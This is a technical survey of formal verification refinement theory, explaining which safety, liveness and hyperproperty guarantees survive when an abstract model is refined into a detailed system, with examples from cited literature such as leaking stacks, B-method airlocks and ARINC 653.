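# Safety properties that hold in abstract models but fail after refinement

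## Models, properties and what refinement means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Hardware designers have used it for decades on circuits and communication protocols, and researchers now try to apply it to neural networks and to AI systems that steer vehicles or act on a person's behalf. A proof has to be about a mathematical object, so it requires a mathematical description of the system, which almost always leaves things out. For example, an engineer may prove that a robot arm never enters a marked zone, but the proof is about equations that describe the arm. The physical arm can still enter the zone even when the proof has no mistake in it.

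The *abstract model* is the simplified description. The *detailed system* is what the engineer ultimately wants the guarantee to cover, which may be a fuller description or the real machine in its surroundings.

### States, traces and properties

A *state* is a snapshot of everything a model tracks. In a model of a small program that can read a private file and send data over a network, each state records only whether the program has read the file and whether its network connection is open. A *transition system* consists of a set of states, a subset in which a run may start, and a relation listing the possible steps from one state to the next. The program starts with the file unread and the connection open. It can send data while the connection is open, close the connection but never reopen it, and read the file only while the connection is closed. A *trace* is the record of a single run,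 such as "send, send, close, read".

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that much of the later literature uses. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and define a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs are in the set. These properties are now commonly called *trace properties* to distinguish them from other kinds of requirements. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. One can check each run for a read followed by a write without knowing anything about the other runs.

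The same requirement is a *safety property*, meaning informally that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider's exact condition is that for every infinite trace σ outside the property P, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ lies in P. A violation therefore occurs at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired. Once the program has read the file and then sent data, it has violated the requirement, whatever it does later.

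A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation in P. For example, "every request eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property. However long a request has waited, the reply may still come, so no finite observation can refute the property. Similarly, a guarantee that a machine will eventually stop when told to allows a delay of any length. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. If every request must get a reply within ten seconds, an observer with a clock can identify the moment of failure.

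Alpern and Schneider also proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those in P̄ but not in P. The intersection of P̄ and L is then P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would lie in P̄ and outside P, and deleting them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, contradicting the choice of P̄. The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. One looks for an invariant to prove safety, and typically proves liveness by showing that some quantity keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

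An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step keeps true. One invariant of the program above is "if it has read the file, the connection is closed." This holds at the start because the file is unread. Sending doesn't change whether the file has been read or whether the connection is closed, closing the connection cannot make the condition false, and the program reads the file only when the connection is already closed. So the condition holds in every state of every run, and since sending needs an open connection, no send can follow a read. Checking the start and three kinds of step is enough to prove this for infinitely many runs.

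### Leaving things out

That two-fact program is an abstract model. A real program would also have file contents, memory buffers, half-finished transfers and an operating system underneath. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, define the link between the two levels as a function h that maps each detailed state to an abstract one. In the example, h would keep only the two facts. The abstract system must meet two conditions. If the detailed system can start in state s, the abstract one can start in h(s), and if the detailed system can step from s to s′, the abstract one can step from h(s) to h(s′). A model that meets these conditions is an *over-approximation*, meaning it allows everything the detailed system can do, and possibly more.

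As long as both conditions hold, if every run of the abstract system meets a requirement on single runs, so does every run of the detailed system. This rules out the dangerous error, in which the model passes and the system fails. If the abstract system fails, the detailed system may or may not fail. Suppose we simplify the example further and record only whether the program has read the file. The abstract state "file read" then represents both a detailed state with the connection closed and one with it open, where sending is possible. The coarser model therefore contains the run "read, send", which is a false alarm because the program never reaches a state with the file read and the connection open.

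### Two meanings of "refinement"

In the theory of verification, refinement is a relation between two sets of traces, whereas in everyday speech refining a model means adding detail to it. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, say that a lower-level specification implements a higher-level one if the higher-level one allows every externally visible behaviour that the lower-level one does. Refinement in this strict sense can remove visible behaviour or leave it unchanged, but it cannot add any.

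*Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) shows the difference between the two senses with a puzzle about a digital clock. Tape covers the minute display, so only the hour is visible. In the obvious specification, the hour starts somewhere from 1 to 12 and advances by one at every step. With the tape off, the natural specification of the full clock has one step per minute, so the hour stays the same for fifty-nine steps and changes on the sixtieth. The detailed clock is not a strict refinement of the simple one, because the original specification requires the hour to change at every step, even though the hour display behaves exactly as it did before.

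Lamport argues that the first specification was wrong. It should have allowed stuttering steps, which leave the hour unchanged, because a person who sees only the hour cannot tell whether such steps occur. But allowing stuttering also allows a clock that stops forever, so Lamport adds the liveness condition that the clock keeps advancing. After both changes, every trace of the full clock, with the minutes ignored, is a trace of the hour clock.

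The faulty requirement was a safety property. Alpern and Schneider discuss a property of the same form, that a variable differs in any two successive states, and argue that it should count as safety. Being a safety property was not enough to preserve the requirement under refinement, because the strict relation was missing.

Comparing traces from two levels also requires a translation between them. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, the high-level specification gives a register the initial value −3, and the low-level one gives it the bits 1111100. Whether the low-level specification implements the high-level one depends on how the bits are read as integers. They represent −3 in the ones' complement convention, but −4 in two's complement, which nearly all current computers use.

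### Why guarantees carry over, and how one can be lost

M is the set of the model's traces, D is the set of the detailed system's traces after translation into the model's terms, and P is a trace property.

- Proving the property on the model means showing that M ⊆ P (every trace in M is also in P).
- Strict refinement means that D ⊆ M.
- Hence D ⊆ P, so the detailed system has the property too.

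The argument requires only that P be a set of traces, so it covers liveness as well as safety. Clarkson and Schneider state without qualification that refinement never invalidates a trace property.

So making a model more realistic does not by itself weaken a guarantee. If the proof on the model is correct and the detailed system still does the forbidden thing, some part of the three-line argument did not apply. This can happen in four places.

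- The detailed system is not a refinement of the model. The real file-reading program might contain a routine that reopens dropped connections, a step the model lacks, and so it might send data after a read.
- The requirement is not a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely, so that the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is; a version that always outputs the secret has only traces that the original had, and it leaks the secret every time. (Requirements like this one, on the whole set of runs, are *hyperproperties*.)
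- The words of the property mean something else at the detailed level. Lamport's story has a replacement clock whose minutes can change a moment before its hour, so that the display goes from 7:59 to 7:00 to 8:00; a translation that reads the passing 7:00 as 7:59 makes the new clock a refinement of the old one, but a person who glances up at the wrong instant still sees 7:00 at eight o'clock.
- An assumption about the environment is false. The model of the file-reading program takes for granted that nobody else touches the connection, and an administrator who reopens it by hand after the read defeats the guarantee without any fault in the program.

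Strictly speaking, a false assumption about the environment is a special case of failed refinement, since the program together with the administrator has traces that the model lacks. It has its own entry because it needs a different remedy. An engineer could compare the code with the model line by line and never find the administrator. The shift in meaning is probably the hardest of the four to catch, because every formal check can succeed. D is a subset of P, but the error is in the translation that produced D.

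### Where the methods come from

Most of the tools come from three lines of work in computer science. One is stepwise refinement, in which a programmer starts from a specification and makes it more concrete in stages until a computer can run it. Ralph-Johan Back's 1978 doctoral thesis studied when such stages are correct and started what became the refinement calculus, a set of rules for turning specifications into programs without losing correctness. Carroll Morgan later developed it into a textbook method. Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness for programs in 1977. According to Clarkson and Schneider, he took them from the theory of Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent processes.

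Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s, works in the opposite direction. It starts from a finished program and runs it, in effect, on coarse descriptions of its data. An analysis might keep only the signs of numbers, which is enough to determine that a positive number times a negative one is negative, but not to determine the sign of their sum. *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the method, attributes the limits of such tools to undecidability, the fact that no algorithm can answer every question about every program. A tool that always finishes and never misses a violation must sometimes raise a false alarm, though engineers have built tools that raise very few or none for particular families of programs.

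In model checking, a computer searches the states of a finite transition system for a violation. Large systems are hard to check because each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. Clarke and colleagues describe how the manageable size grew. An algorithm presented in 1983 verified a simple communication protocol with 20 states. Special languages for describing transition systems then made it possible to check examples with several thousand states. Binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical formulas, raised the figure to 10^20 by 1990 and soon past 10^100. Their own paper added abstraction and handled a processor circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10^1300 reachable states, too many for any computer to visit one at a time. The method works because the abstract model merges enormous numbers of states, and the tool can build an approximate abstract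 model directly from the program text without constructing the full system.

Simplified models are at least as necessary for AI systems. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4700 possible inputs. Size alone does not make analysis impossible, as the circuit shows. But a circuit's designers know what each register is for, so they have a good idea of which values an abstraction can safely merge. Training sets a neural network's weights, and they come with no such explanation of their purpose.

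One can prove that D ⊆ M for a circuit, because its full description is a mathematical object. A system's surroundings, such as the street a self-driving car drives on or the person who instructs an assistant, have no such description. Someone has to invent a model of them, perhaps a few equations of motion in the car's case or, for the person, a player in a game who knows what she wants and chooses accordingly. Nobody has D written down, so D ⊆ M is an empirical hypothesis that observation can support or refute but no proof can establish.

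## Which kinds of property survive added detail

Proving that D ⊆ M takes a lot of work, and for some requirements that work is wasted because the requirement can fail in D even when the inclusion holds. Strict refinement can only remove runs, so it helps to write the requirement down before starting the proof and check whether removing runs can make a system that meets the requirement break it.

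### Safety and liveness

Safety properties survive refinement, by the inclusion argument, but a violation can still go unnoticed if it occurs between the states that the method checks. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives an example in the B method, in which a developer specifies a "machine" with variables, an invariant and operations, and a tool lists what the developer must prove at each refinement. The machine is an airlock whose invariant is that its two doors are never open together. A malicious developer refines the operation "open door 1" so that, under some obscure condition, it also opens door 2, waits, and locks door 2 again before the operation ends. B compares only the states before and after each operation, so the refinement is valid even though both doors are open during the operation. To exclude such a refinement, the specification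 has to treat each door movement as a separate step.

Liveness properties also survive refinement if the comparison covers complete runs, but not if it covers only their finite beginnings. For example, a program that accepts a request and then hangs violates "every request eventually gets a reply", but its record at every moment is also the beginning of some correct run. A program that does nothing has only the empty record, which is a beginning of every run, so by this standard it refines every specification.

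This danger arises in practice because many refinement proofs match the two systems step by step, which doesn't show that an operation ever finishes. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, describe an operation that adds to a shared number and returns the old value. In the model this is one indivisible step, so two threads that call it both finish. The implementation reads the number, computes the sum, and writes it back only if a check succeeds; otherwise it starts again. In the algorithm they consider, the check fails whenever another thread has read the number since this thread's own read. A scheduler (the part of the system that decides which thread runs next) can alternate the two threads' reads so that both retry forever. The usual step-by-step proof, called a *forward simulation*, still succeeds, because each step of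 the implementation matches either the model's indivisible step or no step at all.

Their repair adds a progress condition, which requires each detailed step that matches nothing in the model to lower some quantity that cannot fall forever. This rules out an endless run of unmatched steps. No such quantity exists for the retrying implementation, so the proof now correctly fails.

### "It is always possible to"

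Suppose an operator must always be able to stop a machine. Read literally, this means that from every state the machine can reach, at least one continuation leads to a halt. No single run can violate this requirement, because it doesn't require any particular run to halt. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar requirement, that from every initial state some run terminates, though not all runs must, and conclude that no trace property is equivalent to it.

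Strict refinement does not preserve requirements that an action remain possible. For example, an abstract model may allow a machine, in every state, either to keep working or to halt on command. If a detailed version disconnects the stop command, its only run is to keep working forever. The model also includes that run, since an operator might never give the command. The detailed version is therefore a valid refinement, even though it can no longer be stopped.

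Claims that something can happen carry over in the opposite direction, from the refined system to the abstract one. *A Formal Development Cycle for Security Engineering in Isabelle* (2020) proves that if the refined system can reach a given kind of state, the abstract one can too. An abstract model can therefore establish that something is impossible in the refined system, but evidence that something is possible has to come from the refined system itself.

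An engineer can partly avoid this problem by rewriting the requirement as "whenever the stop command arrives, the machine halts within one second", which is a safety property and survives refinement. But it holds trivially in a system where the command can never arrive, so the engineer also needs to check that the command gets through in every state of the detailed system.

### The refinement paradox

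Secrecy fails for a related reason, as the earlier system that could output a secret bit showed. In a slightly simpler version, each run of the model consists of a secret bit h and one output, which can be 0 or 1 whatever h is. The possible runs, written (h, output), are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The requirement is that the set of possible outputs be the same for both values of h, and the model meets it because that set is {0, 1} in both cases.

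Deleting the runs (0,1) and (1,0) leaves a program that always prints its secret. Checking the two remaining runs separately reveals nothing wrong with either.

Most refinements of this model leak information about the secret. A working refinement must keep at least one output for each value of the secret, which leaves three options for h = 0 and three for h = 1, so there are nine refinements, counting the model itself. Only three have the same possible outputs for both values of h: the program that always outputs 0, the one that always outputs 1, and the original model, which allows either output. The other six leak something, and two of those, the program that copies the secret and the one that inverts it, reveal it every time.

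In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) writes the same thing as a refinement of "choose v from T" into "set v to h", and identifies two uses of a free choice in a specification. The choice can represent freedom left to the implementer, or someone's ignorance of what will happen when the program runs. Refinement removes the freedom, but the model's secrecy depended on the ignorance. This is still called the "refinement paradox", although McIver and Morgan object that there is no paradox. Refinement preserves only some properties, and ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed either.

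Jaeger and Hardin show that a developer can hide a private-key leak in a valid B refinement. B lets a refinement introduce variables that the specification lacks, which has legitimate uses. In one of their harmless examples, the specification stores a set of numbers and the implementation keeps only the largest. In another example, the specification is a machine with no variables and one operation, which returns true or false. Their refinement copies a private key into a hidden variable, and each call then returns the key's last bit as true or false and shifts the key by one place. The refinement satisfies every proof obligation, yet a caller who knows the trick can recover a 256-bit key in 256 calls.

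One login manager has an operation that returns the list of accounts, and its specification leaves the order open. A malicious developer can refine this operation to return the list in ascending order if the root password is below a certain guess and in descending order otherwise. By changing the guess between calls, the developer can halve the remaining possible passwords each time.

Fixing the list's order in the specification would close that channel. But Jaeger and Hardin think it is impractical to require that specifications leave no freedom anywhere, because B cannot express that requirement and a later change in how the program stores its data can bring the freedom back. They also try specifying the returned list as a fixed function of the set of accounts. The list then reveals nothing about the password, but the program can still leak information about it by waiting 10 time units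 in one case and 20 in the other. They attribute this to refinement being concerned with the result a program gives, when confidentiality depends on how the program arrives at it.

### A correct stack that leaks

The same loss can occur with no malicious programmer. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) starts from a published stack that several threads can use at once. The stack is *linearizable*, meaning that each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its call and its return. It therefore refines an atomic stack, which actually executes its operations one at a time. Refinement here means that anything a program can observe with the published stack, it could also observe with the atomic one.

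The test program has three threads. Thread 1 pushes 0 and then pops a value into a public variable, low1. Thread 2 pushes 1 and then pops a value into another public variable, low2. Once both pushes have finished, thread 3 pushes 2 and then reads a secret bit. The scheduler may base its decisions on everything that has happened so far. The requirement is that no scheduler can make low1 equal the secret in every run, and that no scheduler can make low2 equal the secret in every run.

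An atomic stack satisfies this property. Any pop that runs after the secret arrives also runs after the push of 2. If only one pop is left, it returns 2, which isn't a bit. If both are left, they return 2 and whichever of 0 and 1 was pushed later, so neither variable can match the bit pushed earlier. A pop that ran before the secret arrived returned its value before thread 3 had read the secret.

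The concurrent stack keeps its items in an array. A pop first reads how far the array is filled, then walks down from there and takes the first item it finds. The scheduler lets 0 and then 1 be pushed, and pauses both pops just after they read the fill level. Thread 3 then pushes 2 above the range that either pop will search and reads the secret. If the secret is 1, the scheduler lets thread 1 go first and take the 1. If the secret is 0, thread 2 goes first and takes the 1, which leaves the 0 for thread 1. In both cases low1 equals the secret.

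Both of these runs are possible with the atomic stack, where both pops would have come before the push of 2. The atomic stack rules out only a scheduler that chooses between the runs after seeing the secret. As with the single bit, no individual run violates the property, but the set of runs does.

*Strong linearizability* repairs this by forbidding late decisions about the order of operations. Proving linearizability means assigning the operations an order in which they could have happened one at a time. The strong version also requires the order assigned to any beginning of a run to be a beginning of the order assigned to the whole run, so later events can extend the order but not change it. The leaking stack does not meet this requirement. Both pops must come before the push of 2, so their order must be fixed by the time that push finishes. But one continuation requires thread 1's pop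 to come first, and the other requires thread 2's.

Attiya and Enea derive this from a more general relation, strong observational refinement. It requires that for every scheduler of a program using the detailed object, some scheduler of the same program using the abstract object produces exactly the same set of observable runs. Since the sets are equal, every requirement on sets of runs carries over, including those about probabilities of the program's own coin flips. They prove that the relation holds exactly when a forward simulation exists, and that it coincides with strong linearizability when the abstract object is atomic. Their proof covers only finite runs. Infinite runs need the progress condition that Derrick and colleagues added. *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects* (2026) cites a later theorem by Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim that a weakened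 form of that simulation is necessary and sufficient.

According to *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (2025), programmers can build a strongly linearizable implementation of any object from compare-and-swap, a processor instruction that replaces a value only if it still equals an expected one. With weaker instructions such as read, write, swap and test-and-set, several common objects have linearizable implementations but provably no strongly linearizable ones.

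The alternative is to make the model less idealized. Attiya and Enea do this for an operation that takes a snapshot of an array while other threads write to it. Their model takes several instantaneous snapshots, rather than one, and returns any of them. In this model too, a scheduler can exploit the late choice of which snapshot to return, so a secrecy proof that succeeds on the model carries over to the implementation. *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (2024) applies the same strategy to shared registers.

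### The condition that separates survivors from the rest

Clarkson and Schneider show that ordinary refinement preserves the *subset-closed* hyperproperties and no others. A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a set of runs meets it, every subset does too. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) gives an example with three runs. A hyperproperty met only by the sets {t₁} and {t₂, t₃} is not subset-closed, because deleting t₃ leaves {t₂}, which does not meet it. It becomes subset-closed if {t₂}, {t₃} and the empty set also meet it.

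The form of a property usually shows whether it is subset-closed. Properties of the form "no run is bad", which include every trace property, are subset-closed. So are properties of the form "no two runs clash", since deleting runs cannot create a clash. Properties of the form "every run has a partner" are not, because deleting runs can remove a run's partner. For example, refinement can destroy *generalized noninterference*, a definition of secrecy that requires, for any two runs, a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Refinement preserves another definition, *observational determinism*. It requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to a public user continue to look the same to that user.

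Several requirements on AI systems also compare runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists robustness and information flow as properties that cannot be judged from individual executions. The table applies the test to robustness, individual fairness and some similar requirements.

| Requirement | Form | Survives strict refinement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness: inputs that differ slightly get nearly the same output | No two runs clash | Yes |
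| Individual fairness: applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, get the same decision | No two runs clash | Yes |
| Group fairness: two groups have equal acceptance rates | Compares proportions over all runs | No |
| Recourse: every rejected applicant could have been accepted after some change | Every run has a partner | No |
| Mean response time over all runs is at most one second | Average over all runs | No |

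Limits on averages do not survive refinement. If 99 runs take half a second and one takes 20 seconds, the mean is about 0.7 seconds, but a refinement may keep only the slow run. Clarkson and Schneider note that a limit on the longest response would be a safety property, so that stricter requirement does survive. Claims about which action is best do not, because they depend on the alternatives.

Robustness and individual fairness can also be expressed as properties of single runs, by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as one system. A clash between two runs then becomes an ordinary bad state. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works, using k copies, for any safety-like requirement whose violations involve at most a fixed number k of runs. If D ⊆ M, every pair of runs from D is also a pair from M, so the argument for single runs applies to pairs unchanged.

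The drawback is that the model must meet the requirement in the first place. "Any two runs" includes two runs on the same input, so a model that allows several outputs for one input, as over-approximations of neural networks typically do, fails unless the requirement tolerates the difference between those outputs. The one-bit model fails observational determinism for the same reason, so the analyst rejects it before anyone refines it, and the paradox does not arise. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) points out that free choices are useful in the intermediate stages of a development because they postpone decisions, and that suitable intermediate specifications may therefore be hard to find.

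Robustness around one known input avoids the difficulty. "Every image within distance ε of this one gets the label *stop sign*" is a trace property, which means one can check it run by run and prove it using a loose model. Robustness for every pair of similar images is a much stronger requirement.

*Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) confirms that a compiler preserves all subset-closed hyperproperties if the compiled program has only runs that the source program also has. But when the two levels describe runs in different terms, the translated requirement may be weaker than the original. For example, a ban on leaks can become a ban with exceptions.

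### Refinement with extra obligations

If a requirement isn't subset-closed, one can either replace it with a stricter requirement that is, or keep it and put stronger conditions on the refinement.

Morgan takes the second route by adding a *shadow* H to the semantics, the set of values that the hidden variable h might have as far as an adversary can tell. A refinement can enlarge the shadow but not shrink it. If h may be 0 or 1, the shadow is still {0, 1} after a free choice of the visible variable v, but contains only the true value after "set v to h". The paradoxical refinement is therefore invalid, while refinements that involve only visible variables remain valid.

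The method requires pessimistic assumptions about the adversary. Consider a program that sets v to the secret h, then sets v to 0, then chooses v freely. Setting v to 0 just before a free choice makes no difference, so a developer may drop that step, and may then refine the free choice into leaving v alone. The resulting program only sets v to h, which reveals the secret. If developers are to refine fragments without searching the whole program for secrets, the original program must already count as leaking h. Morgan's adversary therefore remembers every intermediate value of v and sees which branch the program takes.

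*Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) applies the shadow to systems that include people and physical parts, with a public flight-tracking service as the example. Aircraft detour around certain secret locations, so anyone who watches the map can infer where those are. In the repaired specification, the service shows each aircraft on its planned route and records the real position in a hidden variable. The shadow no longer shrinks, but the map sometimes shows false positions.

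When a secrecy property is defined by comparing two runs, the refinement proof must also compare two runs. An ordinary step-by-step proof is often drawn as a square, with a model step on one side and the matching detailed step on the opposite side. Comparing two runs at each level turns the square into a cube. In *Verifying that a compiler preserves concurrent value-dependent information-flow security*, Sison and Murray (2019) split the cube into three smaller obligations. One is close to ordinary refinement, and the other two together ensure that the added detail introduces no timing or termination leaks. For a program that branches on a secret, the split reduced the proof's complexity by 44%. Sison and Murray then proved that a small compiler from a simple programming language to assembly-style code preserves secrecy for multithreaded programs.

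Threads make the problem harder because they can read each other's intermediate states. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a message-sending routine that adds one to a counter, checks whether the sender may write to the receiver, and subtracts the one again if not. The state is secure before and after the call but, as in the airlock example, not during it. A thread on another processor core can read the counter before the subtraction and detect the forbidden attempt. Earlier methods for concurrent systems could catch such steps, but they worked properly only for policies of complete isolation. Real systems often need controlled release, in which information may pass from A to C only through B.

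The new method has six conditions. Three together define ordinary refinement: the initial states match, and each detailed step either matches a particular step of the model or is silent, leaving the matched model state unchanged. The other three concern security.

- Matched steps belong to the same thread. Without this, a proof could excuse a forbidden message from A to C by matching it with a permitted message from B to C.
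- The two levels have compatible policies on who may send information to whom (in both of their case studies, the same policy).
- Two detailed states look alike to an observer exactly when the model states matched with them do. It follows that a silent step cannot change what anyone sees, which rules out the counter.

Sun and colleagues applied the method to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems that keep applications apart. They found two covert channels that earlier work had reported in the single-core version. The first arises because a sender learns from the return code whether the receiver's queue is full, so the receiver can signal to the sender by emptying it. The second arises because the system doesn't check that a communication port belongs to the application using it. The corrected design checks the port and silently drops messages when the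 queue is full, so it gives up reliable delivery to preserve secrecy. Their other case is a sealed-bid auction in which only a publishing component may release anything to the bidders, and only after bidding has closed.

The method treats scheduling as independent of secrets and doesn't cover leaks through timing. It also excludes models that allow free choices an observer can see, as the verified operating-system kernels seL4 and CertiKOS do, so it rejects the one-bit model. It therefore relies on a stricter requirement as well as a stricter refinement. Sun and colleagues use those kernels to argue that the restriction is a minor limitation in practice.

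For ARINC 653, the security conditions took 48 lines of machine-checked proof, while the step-by-step matching took 848.

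## Proving that the detailed system refines the model

D ⊆ M is a claim about whole runs, which nobody can check one at a time. Step-by-step matching, which made up most of the ARINC 653 proof, replaces this claim with conditions on starting states and single steps.

### Matching starts and steps

The engineer first chooses a relation R between detailed and abstract states, where R(d, a) means that a is an acceptable summary of d. Three conditions then have to hold.

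1. Related states look the same from outside, after translation.
2. Every starting state of the detailed system is related to some starting state of the model.
3. If R(d, a) holds and the detailed system can step from d to d′, the model can step from a to some a′ for which R(d′, a′) holds.

For any run of the detailed system, the second condition gives an abstract state to start from and the third gives another for each further step, so the model has a run that looks the same. A relation with these properties is a *forward simulation*. The function h that Clarke and colleagues use is the special case in which every detailed state corresponds to exactly one abstract state.

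Abadi and Lamport also use a function, called the *refinement mapping*. It may map a detailed step to no abstract step, provided the abstract state stays the same. Their definition adds a fourth condition, for liveness, which is the only one that concerns whole runs. It requires every complete run that the detailed specification allows to map to a run that meets the model's liveness requirement.

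One example is a queue. The model's internal state is the sequence of items waiting, while the implementation stores the items in an array. Suppose the code also keeps two counters, one for the first occupied slot and one for the next free slot. The mapping takes the items between the counters as the model's sequence. To add an item, the code writes it into the free slot and then advances the second counter. The write leaves the mapped sequence unchanged, so it needs no matching model step, and advancing the counter matches the model's "add". If a programmer swaps the two lines, advancing the counter adds whatever old value was in the slot to the mapped sequence. The model has no step that adds a stale item, so the proof fails at that line. If another thread can remove items at that moment, the failure is a real bug.

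### When the obvious mapping does not exist

A correct implementation may have no refinement mapping, for example because the model's state includes information that the implementation has discarded. In Abadi and Lamport's example, the specification has a hidden three-bit clock, but the system only needs to display the lowest bit. An implementation that alternates between 0 and 1 is correct, but no function can recover three bits from one. Adding a *history variable* to the implementation solves this by recording past events without affecting the program's behavior. A forward simulation doesn't need a history variable, because it is a relation and can pair one detailed state with several abstract ones.

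Refinement is harder to prove when the model makes a choice earlier than the implementation does. Abadi and Lamport's example displays ten values, but two bits are enough to show the problem. The model fixes both bits at the start and then displays them in turn, while the implementation picks each bit as it displays it. Both have the same four visible runs. A forward simulation must pair the implementation's starting state with a model state in which both bits are already fixed, say as 0 and 1. The implementation can then display 1 first, which the model cannot match from that state.

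A *backward simulation* solves this by constructing the abstract run from its end. The two-bit run ends with both bits on display, which shows the right initial choice. For every detailed step from d to d′, and every a′ related to d′, there must be some a related to d from which the model can step to a′. Every detailed state must have at least one related abstract state, and every abstract state related to a detailed starting state must itself be a starting state.

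A proof can't work backward from the end of an infinite run. Abadi and Lamport describe a machine that makes a hidden choice of a number n, counts upward, and stops within n + 1 steps. An implementation that counts forever matches this machine on every finite beginning, since n could have been larger, but the machine itself can't count forever. They therefore require that only finitely many hidden choices be compatible with each finite stretch of visible behaviour.

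Abadi and Lamport's counterpart to backward simulation is the *prophecy variable*, which guesses a future choice so that the implementation can make it as early as the model does. Engineers already used history variables, but according to a later note on Abadi and Lamport's paper, Jim Saxe had found a simple example that history variables could not handle. Abadi and Lamport proved a completeness theorem stating that if one specification implements another, adding both kinds of variable makes a refinement mapping possible. The theorem has conditions, including the finiteness requirement, but engineers can always meet them for safety properties by writing the specifications in a suitable form. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives practical rules for adding these variables in Lamport's specification language and uses them to verify a simplified snapshot algorithm.

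Either a forward or a backward simulation is enough to carry safety properties over to the detailed system, but preserving secrecy against an adaptive scheduler requires a forward simulation, which Attiya and Enea's leaking stack lacks.

### Statements about all possible futures

Forward simulation also preserves some requirements that refer to what could still happen. In the two-bit model, once the first bit is on display, the second is already fixed, so either every continuation shows 0 or every continuation shows 1. In the implementation, both values are still possible at that point, although the two systems have identical sets of runs. No trace property can express this difference, but *branching-time* logics can because their formulas may include "on every path from here" or "on some path from here" at any point.

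Clarke and colleagues proved that if a formula uses only "on every path" and the model satisfies it, the detailed system satisfies it too. In their proof, h maps every detailed path from a state s to a model path from h(s), so a condition that holds on all the model's paths from h(s) also holds on the images of all detailed paths from s. Induction on the structure of the formula extends this to nested statements, such as "on every path, the system reaches a state from which every path avoids the hazard". The result also implies that the two-bit systems cannot have a forward simulation, since "the second bit is settled" is a formula of this kind.

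A property that holds "on some path" of the abstract model need not carry over to the detailed system, as the disconnected stop command showed, and neither need absence of deadlock. If a detailed state with no exit maps to the same abstract state as one that has an exit, the model appears able to continue. Clarke and two colleagues say the engineer must then prove a stronger property, that the system makes progress. According to a footnote, one of the three considers this the right goal anyway, preferring "systems that will do something useful to those that might". An exact abstraction would preserve formulas about some path as well as those about all paths, but in their experience it allows very little simplification.

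To verify their 16-bit multiplier, the tool tracked remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 instead of the actual products. No two of these numbers share a factor, and their product is 110,880, which exceeds the 65,536 possible 16-bit outputs, so the five remainders together determine the result. The check took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time, while checking the full multiplier was impractical. But the requirement allowed the circuit to report an overflow instead of a product, so a multiplier that always reported overflow would have passed. A second abstraction, which recorded only how many bits each number needs, ruled this out in less than a minute.

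### Refinement by weakest preconditions

The refinement calculus defines refinement by the goals a program is guaranteed to achieve, rather than by its runs. For a program S and a goal Q, the *weakest precondition* wp(S, Q) is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees S will finish in a state satisfying Q. Program T refines S if wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) for every Q, which means T is guaranteed to achieve any goal that S is guaranteed to achieve from the same starting state. *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps* (2011) encodes this definition for a proof assistant.

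Suppose S means "if n > 0, set x to 1 or 2; otherwise anything may happen, including never finishing", and T means "set x to 1".

| Goal | Starting states from which S guarantees it | Starting states from which T guarantees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x < 3 | Those with n > 0 | All |
| x = 1 | None | All |
| x = 2 | None | None |

In each row T's set includes S's, and the same holds for every other goal, so T refines S. T removes a choice and also works from more starting states. *Bunch theory* (2019) states these as two separate conditions: the result T establishes must imply the result S establishes, and T must terminate whenever S does.

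*Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) treats both programs and specifications as contracts between agents, so a correct program is one that refines its specification. Refinement is transitive because implication is, so a developer can take many small steps and know that the last program still refines the first. *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2017) extends the idea to components that run indefinitely. The precondition is then a set of input sequences, and a *legal* input sequence is one on which the component does not fail. When the goal is one that any output satisfies, the definition of refinement requires every input sequence that is legal for the original to be legal for the refinement.

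### Components with inputs

The step-matching conditions treat inputs and outputs alike, so they allow a detailed component to accept fewer inputs than its model. Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues (2002) point out in *Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces* that a larger design containing such a component can deadlock when another part sends an input that the model would have accepted but the component refuses. Every safety property still holds, because a deadlocked system takes no further step that could violate one.

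In *alternating* refinement, every input that is legal for the model must be legal for the detailed component, and when both receive the same legal inputs, the component may produce only outputs that the model could produce. The component can therefore restrict its own outputs but not the inputs its environment may send. The step-by-step version of this relation is called alternating simulation.

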